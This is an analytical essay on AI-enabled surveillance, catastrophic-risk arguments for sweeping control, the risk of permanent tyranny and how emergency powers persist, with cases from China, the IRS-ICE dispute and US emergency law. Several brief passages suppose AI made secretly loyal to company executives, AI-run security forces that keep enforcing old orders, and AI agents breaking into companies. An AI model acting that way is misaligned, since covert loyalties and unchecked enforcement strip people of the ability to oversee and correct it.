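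The result for facial recognition alone is close to the threshold of statistical significance, though the result for AI and cameras together is stronger. The incident reports came from the news, so some of the missing unrest may have gone unreported. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less politically sensitive incidents, which is some evidence against that explanation. They also caution that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

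Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, measured example of machines replacing people who might refuse orders. The purchases also helped the industry grow. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, some for commercial customers. Such companies also became more likely to export.

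All this evidence concerns one technology in one autocracy and predates today's AI models. The claim that a government could use AI to find an offence by every opponent is still a prediction. The shopkeeper example shows that this is arithmetically possible, but not that any government has done it.

### American tax records

In August 2025, the US government joined two large databases to find people it wanted to deport. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million taxpayers, and the IRS returned more than 47,000 matches.

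A tax privacy law from the 1970s was an obstacle to the IRS-ICE data sharing agreement. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that brought a related lawsuit, an agency that wants a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation must first supply the address it already has, the name of the responsible investigator and the reason the information is relevant. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that this rule limits access to people whom the government has already specifically identified. The limit keeps investigators from doing what Jackson warned against.

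The rule also makes mass searches labor-intensive. If clerks spent ten minutes checking each of 1.28 million requests, they would need more than 200,000 hours, or a year's work for over 100 people. The IRS avoided that work by matching names and taxpayer numbers automatically. Law & Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information* reports that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly counted about 42,695 violations, roughly nine for every ten matches. The IRS had released addresses even when ICE's request listed the taxpayer's existing address as "Unknown Address" or "Failed to Provide".

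Kollar-Kotelly had blocked further sharing in November 2025, but by then ICE had had the data for more than three months. In February 2026, Indira Talwani, a judge in Massachusetts, barred ICE from using it. She cited the risk that agents would misidentify people, according to FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement* (2026). She also noted that noncitizens pay tens of billions of dollars in federal taxes after decades of assurances that their returns were private. A government that uses tax records to find people may therefore collect less tax.

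The government won a related case later that month, when a federal appeals court in Washington held that the law lets the IRS disclose addresses for criminal investigations in response to a valid request, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. But in September, another panel of the same court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order because the automated procedure let through invalid requests. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the government complained of harm to law enforcement, which the judges called "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Together, the rulings suggest that the IRS can share an address in response to a valid individual request, but cannot process requests in bulk without checking that each one is valid.

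Congress contributed mainly through the law it had passed half a century earlier, though the Congressional Hispanic Caucus says 115 members also filed a brief explaining what Congress had meant by it. Officials mattered too. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement, and the agency's chief risk officer told the court that it had shared some data improperly. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*, a judge used her statement to press the government's lawyer about how the programme actually worked. The September ruling warned officials that wilful disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties, which gives a clerk a reason to refuse to share data but cannot deter a program that matches records automatically.

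ICE was looking for suspected immigration offenders, not political opponents, and the matching the court described required only ordinary automation, not AI. The case still shows that a democracy's courts can stop a mass search when a statute requires individual checks. But the outcome depended heavily on that statute. If Congress had allowed bulk matching, the judges would have had much less basis for stopping the search.

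### Objections from accuracy, history and citizens' own use

Citizens can use the same tools to monitor officials. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about activists who built facial recognition to identify police officers who hid their names at protests. One developer asked whether a ban in Portland, Oregon, would stop him and learned that it did not cover his private use. Investigators have also used the search logs of Flock Safety's customers to expose the vague reasons officers gave for their searches.

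Identifying an abusive officer helps activists most where a newspaper can publish the officer's name and a court will hear the complaint. Where a government has already silenced courts and the press, it may achieve little and put the activist in danger. Activists also can't obtain passport files or arrest anyone, so an equally good tool gives them much less power than it gives the police.

Another objection is that inaccurate systems waste their owners' time. Suppose police scan a million faces to find 100 wanted people. If the system correctly flags 99 of them but also flags one in every thousand of the others, about 1,000 of its roughly 1,100 alerts are false. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, a police system wrongly matched about 2,000 people with possible criminals. When Amsterdam's officials explained why they abandoned SlimmeCheck, they cited evidence that it performed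 worse than the process it would have replaced.

But inaccuracy protects people most in countries where courts already protect them, because officials there have to justify their decisions. A police force that must explain each arrest to a judge will lose patience with a system that is usually wrong. A ruler who wants to frighten a whole population can tolerate mistakes and may even benefit from them, since people who can't tell what will attract attention may avoid politics altogether. The IJOP's crude rules, for example, did not prevent mass detention in Xinjiang.

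AI did not create authoritarian practices, as Sania and colleagues acknowledge. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. A determined government can watch its people without AI, but the Stasi needed many helpers to do it. When crowds occupied Stasi offices that winter, most of the staff offered no resistance. A government that did the same work with cameras, software and a few hundred analysts would spend far less on surveillance, and far fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders, leak information or quit.

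## Whether catastrophic risk justifies sweeping control

If a new technology let almost anyone kill on a vast scale, surveillance as thorough as the Stasi's could save millions of lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that this possibility gives governments a reason to develop much closer domestic surveillance and much stronger international governance.

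Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far only by luck.

His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. Even if the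 US government had closed every physics department in the country, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery.

### Bostrom's case for policing and global governance

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade.

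The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

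He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
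| 2b | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage for private gain | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though this gives only weak protection |

AI could contribute to more than one of these types of vulnerability. A model that helped an amateur make a pathogen would bring the world closer to Type 1. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might produce Type 2a, and he describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or give up its lead to a more reckless competitor.

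He finds other general remedies inadequate. Halting all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, and secrecy fails because other people rediscover the secret. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because some technologies would let very few people, or just one, devastate civilisation.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI classifies what the wearers are doing and sends suspicious footage to human officers, who can question the wearer remotely or dispatch a drone or the police. He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

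One careless state could make the arrangement fail, so a global authority would have to make every state take part. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution guaranteed privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. This is the most troubling step in the argument for anyone who worries about tyranny, because the constitutional limits that protect a country's citizens would become a threat to everyone else.

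Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the surveillance system after a black ball appeared. Building it would take years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He suggests that a government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused.

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says it gives one reason for more surveillance and global governance, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the arguments against them. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He admits that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Even a well-run system could inspire others to copy it without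 its safeguards.

In a footnote, he considers whether automation could free rulers to kill much of their own population. He adds that such rulers would often have less reason to, because they would already be secure and rich.

Bostrom writes in his summary for policymakers that a general ability to handle Type 1 inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance, though he thinks more targeted measures could protect against some of them. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, who complains that critics often misread Bostrom, describes his claim too narrowly by saying he considers mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions.

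### Permanent tyranny as a catastrophe

Eleven years earlier, the economist Bryan Caplan had warned that sweeping control could be worse than the risks it was meant to prevent. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited with Cirkovic. Totalitarianism is an extreme form of tyranny in which the regime tries to control almost every part of life. By the estimates Caplan cites, the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist regimes together killed about 110 million civilians, but none of them kept up killing on that scale for more than a few decades. He asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

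Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that totalitarian rule softened in the Soviet Union and Maoist China. Both regimes were most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and they softened only after power passed to leaders who were unwilling to keep causing such suffering. Those leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the comparison by closing its borders, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no outside world for its leaders to compare it with and no rivals to overtake it.

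He expects better surveillance to add little to such a regime's lifespan, because the main danger to it comes from secret sceptics who rise within the ruling party. He worries more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters or drugs that keep a dictator alive. AI could be another. If machines with fixed instructions ran the police and the army, a reformer like Mikhail Gorbachev might take office and find them still enforcing his predecessor's orders.

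Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government that later turns totalitarian. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better than today's system does. He also thought a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that no country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do so. That reply would be weaker if automated AI research let the leading country pull further ahead.

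A reader of Caplan's earlier post on Econlib (2005) objected that a would-be despot needs a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers, and a world government would have none. But AI, or terrorists who might misuse it, could serve as the enemy.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously but doubts that it is likely. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Caplan's chapter and on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord counts a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. To become permanent, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world. It would then have to eliminate outside competitors, internal resistance and social change, which 80,000 Hours calls "a tall order".

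### Fear of catastrophe as a route to power

Caplan fears that sincere warnings could lead to tyranny by accident. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks a tyrant could use such warnings deliberately. He argued this in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), partly in reply to Bostrom's paper.

Thiel frames the question in terms of the Antichrist, a figure in Christian prophecy whom he describes as a false humanitarian who rules the whole world. He points out that two works of fiction from the early 1900s never properly explain why people would submit to such a ruler. He thinks nuclear weapons supplied an explanation. The Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety", and people who thought the alternative was the end of the world would give up far more than people in 1750 would have.

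Thiel says we should worry about both dangers, but much more about the world state because "no one's worried about it". Matthew d'Ancona reports in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* that Thiel later told an interviewer that any discussion of existential risks should include the risk of a world state. He is right that it should be included, but neglect is a poor guide to how likely a danger is. Caplan and Bostrom had also written about this danger years earlier.

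He makes a stronger point when he says that AI could still go wrong under the world state, in which case people would have accepted tyranny without escaping catastrophe. He also thinks that halting technological progress would itself be dangerous, because people in an economy that had stopped growing would fight over what was left and politics would become more authoritarian.

Thiel claims that stopping people from developing dangerous AI would in some sense mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". According to New Humanist magazine, he made a similar complaint about a 2024 proposal for international oversight of the computing power used to train advanced models. The proposal had warned that such oversight could "entrench authoritarian regimes". His complaint is exaggerated as long as training the most capable models takes huge data centres, since inspectors could check those without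 reading anyone's keystrokes. It would be more accurate if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

Fortune (2026) observes that the Antichrist in Thiel's essay for the magazine *First Things* looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel has investments to protect, but that does not refute his argument, because a tyrant could exploit fear of AI whether or not Thiel profits from saying so. A bigger problem is that his description fits anyone who warns of catastrophe and calls for international rules, including honest people, so voters cannot use it to tell a would-be tyrant from a worried engineer.

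Opponents of strict controls on AI chips make a related secular argument. They say campaigners for slower AI development often present a choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a short delay in AI's benefits, but leave out how governments would enforce the delay. Whoever controlled the world's computing resources would have immense power. At a time of democratic backsliding, they might use it to make their rule permanent, which could be worse than the catastrophe they had set out to prevent.

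Supporters of chip controls often cite uranium, which governments already restrict. Their opponents reply that inspectors can check that uranium goes only to power stations without knowing how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and the opponents say there is no known way to detect only the dangerous ones while protecting other users' privacy. Their argument does not rule out export controls or rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

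### When the risks break even

Both sides are weighing the risk of catastrophe against the risk of tyranny, and an example shows where they disagree. Suppose controls cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2%, and permanent tyranny would be half as bad as catastrophe. Removing three percentage points of catastrophe risk would then offset adding six points of tyranny risk, so the controls would do more good than harm only if they added less than six points.

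In general, sweeping control breaks even when the added risk of tyranny equals the fall in catastrophe risk divided by the harm of tyranny relative to catastrophe. Changing either input can greatly change this break-even point.

| Catastrophe risk without controls | With controls | Harm of tyranny relative to catastrophe | Break-even rise in tyranny risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Half | 6 points |
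| 5% | 2% | Equal | 3 points |
| 5% | 2% | Double | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 4% | Half | 2 points |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | Half | 0.6 points |
| 25% | 10% | Half | 30 points |

The starting risks in the table are within the range of published opinion about AI. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert estimated a 5% chance that superintelligent AI, if built, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk well below 1%, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10–25%. These figures cover different events and periods, so their average would mean little.

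Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligent AI. If controls cut the risk of catastrophe from 100% to 40%, and tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the controls are worth having unless they raise the risk of tyranny by more than 120 percentage points. No risk can rise by more than 100 points, so the controls would be worth having even if they made tyranny certain. Anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept this conclusion, and this is the kind of reasoning Thiel fears.

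Caplan's figures weigh against accepting a single world government to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose such a government raises the risk of permanent totalitarianism from 5% to 25%, an increase of 20 percentage points. If tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the government would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least ten percentage points to be justified, which is impossible if that risk is only 5% to begin with. But Caplan's estimates cover a thousand years or more, and a catastrophe risk that looks small over a few decades might be much larger over that period.

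Nobody can measure these inputs well. No technology has devastated civilisation and no tyranny has ruled the world, so researchers have no frequencies to work from. Caplan says the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically a single data point. The effect of controls is also a guess, because governments haven't built them yet. If controls could plausibly cut catastrophe risk by 0.3 to 15 points, and tyranny could be from a tenth as bad as catastrophe to twice as bad, the break-even point is between 0.15 and 150 points, a range that rules out almost nothing.

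How bad tyranny would be is a matter of moral judgement as well as evidence. Caplan notes that 75% of Cambodians were still alive after three years under the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime relative to its population. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might therefore consider tyranny much less bad than extinction, while someone who cares about all future generations might consider it worse. Caplan thinks eternal totalitarianism would perhaps be worse than extinction. The calculation also counts only permanent tyranny, so it would leave out a regime that killed millions and collapsed after 40 years.

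The arithmetic still helps show what people disagree about. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action, but he doesn't believe it is. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that of all the dangers in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause, and that AI might be no more likely to kill his readers than air travel. Someone who agreed with him about tyranny but accepted Amodei's estimate of AI risk could reach the opposite conclusion about control.

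### Narrower measures and fallible controllers

The break-even test compares sweeping control with doing nothing, but governments have other options. Suppose sweeping control cuts catastrophe risk from 5% to 2% and adds four percentage points of tyranny risk. If tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, those four points offset two of the three points gained, which leaves sweeping control one point better than doing nothing. Suppose narrower measures cut catastrophe risk only to 3% but add half a point of tyranny risk. They are 1.75 points better than doing nothing, so they are a better choice than sweeping control, even though sweeping control passes the test.

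Bostrom suggests several measures to reduce the risks from biotechnology. Governments could track dangerous materials and equipment, run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, improve protection for whistleblowers, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines for making it. He warns that these measures would cover only some scenarios and might work only for a while. These limits are a good reason to keep looking for stronger measures, but they do not show that the strongest ones would do more good than harm.

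States can cooperate internationally without a world government. Bostrom notes that they dealt successfully with ozone depletion through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. He thinks voluntary agreement may fail on harder problems, as it largely has on nuclear disarmament. A treaty on AI would probably fall between the two in difficulty, since states have far more to gain from AI than they had from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

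The case for sweeping control also depends on the people in charge being competent. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Such regimes can force through projects their leaders care about, such as Stalin's atomic bomb, but are bad at noticing dangers their leaders would rather ignore. An AI safety agency whose engineers feared the president might miss the failure it was created to prevent. If the agency cut the risk of catastrophe only from 5% to 4%, the break-even point would fall from six percentage points to two.

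AI that people can control gives power to whoever controls it, and those controllers may also be malicious. Bostrom suggests a partial remedy called "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system works only if several independent parties give permission, and officials see only the information they legitimately need. He thinks clever cryptography could make such a system effective and fairly hard to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. The system would protect people only while those parties stayed independent, since a president who could appoint or intimidate them all could turn it against his opponents.

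### Disasters, companies and the risk of doing too little

Weak governance can also end in tyranny. In Bostrom's story of a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the government builds a surveillance state only after the first cities are destroyed. It then relies on paid informants, frequent police raids and constant digital monitoring, and it may execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one society breaks down into nuclear civil war.

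If disasters lead to tyranny, preventing them reduces the risk of both. Suppose that without controls there is a 20% chance of a serious AI disaster that civilisation would survive, and that controls cut this to 8%. If one such disaster in four led to permanent tyranny, the controls would remove three percentage points of tyranny risk. They could then directly add nine points of tyranny risk, instead of six, before they did more harm than good.

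But a frightened government does not always respond with repression. After AI agents broke into several companies in 2026, the Trump administration settled for a voluntary accord with developers. Nobody died in those attacks, so that response is weak evidence of how a government would react to a pandemic created with AI. The one-in-four figure is a guess, like the other inputs.

A company could also impose tyranny if no government were strong enough to stop it. Its executives could, for example, make its AI secretly loyal to themselves. Companies already try to keep regulation weak. New Humanist cites a 2025 investigation which found that industry pressure had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The danger of corporate power is a good argument for independent audits and a right to inspect powerful models, but not for making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

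Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse project begun in a crisis. That could happen if its safeguards held. But a government that wanted harsher surveillance in a crisis could keep the existing cameras and software and remove the safeguards.

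## How emergency powers outlast emergencies

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency that let him call up reservists and set aside legal limits on the number of military officers. Presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than two decades, which they could do without a vote in Congress. Another power from that autumn, which let the FBI demand business records, could be extended only by such a vote and expired in 2020.

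An emergency power is a legal power that a government may use only after declaring exceptional circumstances. Declaring an emergency usually moves authority from the legislature and the courts to the executive and reduces citizens' rights. According to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, the share of countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions rose from about 70% at the end of the Second World War to about 90% by 2000. Constitutions also list more grounds for declaring an emergency than they used to.

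### From a declared threat to a permanent office

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call the process by which an emergency begins "securitisation". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its steps. An issue in ordinary politics goes through debates, budgets and votes. Then somebody with authority, usually a government or a military leader, declares that it threatens the existence of something with a claim to survive. This "referent object" is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem, so appeals to safety can begin the process as well as appeals to security.

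The declaration is only a "securitising move", which succeeds if a relevant audience accepts that the threat is existential and that ordinary procedure cannot deal with it. The audience may be the public or a small circle of politicians or generals. If the move succeeds, the government can do things that people would not have tolerated before, such as suspending civil rights. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have treated only terrorism this way.

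That comparison shows that death tolls alone do not decide what becomes an emergency. Fear of terrorism may still be reasonable, since one attack could be far worse than any before it. Securitisation theory explains how people come to accept a threat as existential, not whether they are right. Its founders generally wanted to return issues to ordinary politics, while some critics think climate change is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment.

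Once a government has new powers, it needs people to use them. In 2002 Congress voted to merge all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. ICE, the immigration agency that obtained taxpayers' addresses in 2025, was created in that reorganisation. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism is most likely to harm democracy by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics, rather than through emergency powers.

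Robert Higgs, an economic historian, argued in 1987 that crises make government grow like a ratchet. It expands suddenly when a crisis begins and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and normally grows by 2% a year. A crisis takes it to 3,000, and five years after the crisis began it is down to 1,400. Without the crisis it would have had about 1,100 by then, so the ratchet accounts for roughly 300 posts.

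Higgs cared more about a government's authority than its size. A government can fight a war by hiring soldiers or by conscripting them. Conscription widens its authority and hides part of the war's cost, because draftees bear that part instead of taxpayers. In an AI emergency, a government could similarly rent computing power to test models or order companies to provide it, and the order would look cheaper in the budget.

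Higgs thought government's retreat after a crisis was incomplete partly because agencies and legal precedents survive, and partly because people who have lived through the crisis come to see wider government authority as normal. Repealing emergency powers could also mean that staff lose their jobs and contractors lose income. A legislator who votes to end a power risks blame for the next attack, but gets little credit if nothing happens. Higgs drew his evidence from the United States in the twentieth century, when government had many other reasons to grow, so how much it would have grown without the wars and the Depression is a matter of judgement.

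### States of emergency and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a democracy that otherwise had a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year would have a 7% chance during an emergency. The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the estimate depends a good deal on choices in the analysis.

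Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) measures democracy using data from V-Dem, which draws on assessments by more than 3,000 country experts. The data showed 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Where an emergency coincided with a serious decline, 86% of the democracies eventually collapsed. But some experts may have lowered a country's rating because it had declared an emergency, which would account for part of the correlation between emergencies and democratic decline.

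Leaders who already want to remove checks on their power also have more reason to declare emergencies. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had spent more than a decade changing Turkey's courts and criminal law before the failed coup of 2016. He then declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. Good Authority reports that his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups. Turkey's democracy was already in decline, but the emergency let Erdoğan do in months what might otherwise have taken years of legislation. Lührmann and Rooney regard emergencies as both a possible symptom of democratic decline and something that can make it worse. Their models account for economic development and inequality, but not for leaders' intentions, which no dataset records.

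Natural disasters help separate the effects of emergencies from leaders' prior intentions, because leaders don't choose when disasters happen. *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) used data on almost 100 democracies from 1970 to 2021. It found that countries that suffered repeated climate disasters were significantly more likely to become less democratic, especially if their governments had little capacity to help the victims. The paper attributes this effect to prolonged states of emergency and repression of protests. This makes it less likely that leaders' prior intentions fully explain why democracy declines after emergencies. But disasters also destroy jobs and discredit governments, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the states of emergency.

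The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index of six features to measure what constitutions allow during an emergency (*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, 2018). Half of the index covers how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and which grounds are valid. The other half covers the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

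Natural disasters have killed more people in countries whose constitutions grant more of these powers, although the powers should save lives if they work as intended. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found this using data on disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, after accounting for income, population and the number of people each disaster affected. A constitution that granted all the powers in the second half of the index was associated with about 2.2 times as many deaths as one that granted none. An increase of one standard deviation, a more typical difference between countries, was associated with about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result.

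Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether countries with more disasters had simply written stronger powers into their constitutions, and found almost no relationship. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But actually declaring an emergency made no significant difference to the number of deaths, which fits this explanation poorly, because a government that was abusing emergency powers should do more harm after declaring one. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out abuse, but countries with broad emergency powers may also be worse governed in ways the study did not measure.

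### What happened to pandemic powers

During the Covid-19 pandemic, nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) counts 99 governments, about half the world's total, that had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. Some governments used emergency measures to avoid oversight. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting, so the emergency ran for about six weeks without the parliamentary confirmation the constitution requires. Other leaders acted without declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament.

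Democratic governments have also broken constitutional rules during emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, or 13%, as unlawful, with autocracies more likely to violate their constitutions. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. One possible reason is that democracies put more limits on their leaders in normal times, so leaders who act quickly are more likely to violate one.

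Many of these restrictions did not last. In the second quarter of 2020, V-Dem recorded no violations of democratic standards, or only minor ones, in 48 states. A year later the number was 83, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, which adds that courts and parliaments in many democracies forced governments to weaken their measures. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. The pandemic is good evidence that emergency powers don't always persist. Its course was also unusually easy to follow, since anyone could track infections and deaths and ask why a restriction was still necessary.

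### The National Emergencies Act after *Chadha*

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and about 470 provisions of law that gave the executive extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a president who declares an emergency to say which legal powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, and every six months each house of Congress is supposed to consider whether to end it.

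Congress could originally end a national emergency by passing a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses but not the president's signature. The Supreme Court undermined this method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives alone voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

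Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency in force even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it.

In 2019, President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to obtain money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him, so the emergency lasted until President Joe Biden ended it in January 2021.

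Under the opposite rule, an emergency would lapse unless both houses voted to renew it.

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Who can end the emergency against the president's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Current US law | The president can keep renewing it | 67 senators and 290 representatives together |
| Renewal by majority vote | It ends | 51 senators or 218 representatives |

The figures assume that every member votes and that the vice president breaks ties in the president's favour. Majorities in both houses opposed the border emergency, so a renewal rule would probably have ended it. Senator Mike Lee proposed such a rule in 2019, with the first renewal due within 30 days.

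A renewal rule can also end a power the country still needs. Senators can usually delay a bill indefinitely unless 60 vote to proceed, so without a guaranteed vote, 41 senators could stop a renewal that most of Congress supported. A cyberattack or epidemic might also prevent legislators from meeting. A law could guarantee a prompt vote, let legislators vote remotely, and give the executive a few weeks to act alone.

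Congress can end an emergency by majority vote if the president does not veto the resolution. In April 2023 Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 national emergency. He had opposed the resolution, but it ended the emergency only a month earlier than he had planned. Courts can also hold that a statute does not grant the power a president claims, but American judges have been reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists.

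### What a sunset clause can and cannot do

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Section 215 of the act let the FBI, with approval from a secret court, demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress included a sunset clause, which would end the power on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it, and then renewed it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls.

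In 2015 Congress replaced this bulk collection with a narrower programme, which the NSA later abandoned. In 2020 a federal oversight board found that the narrower programme had cost about $100 million and led to only one significant investigation. That March, the two houses failed to agree on a renewal and section 215 lapsed, although the FBI could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

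The expiry date forced legislators to reconsider the power repeatedly, but they gave it up only after a leak revealed how the NSA used it and an audit showed how little it achieved. The FBI could also fall back on an older, narrower power. By contrast, Bush's emergency never needed a vote to continue, because a president could renew it by publishing a short notice. The armed forces relied on it, and few voters knew about it.

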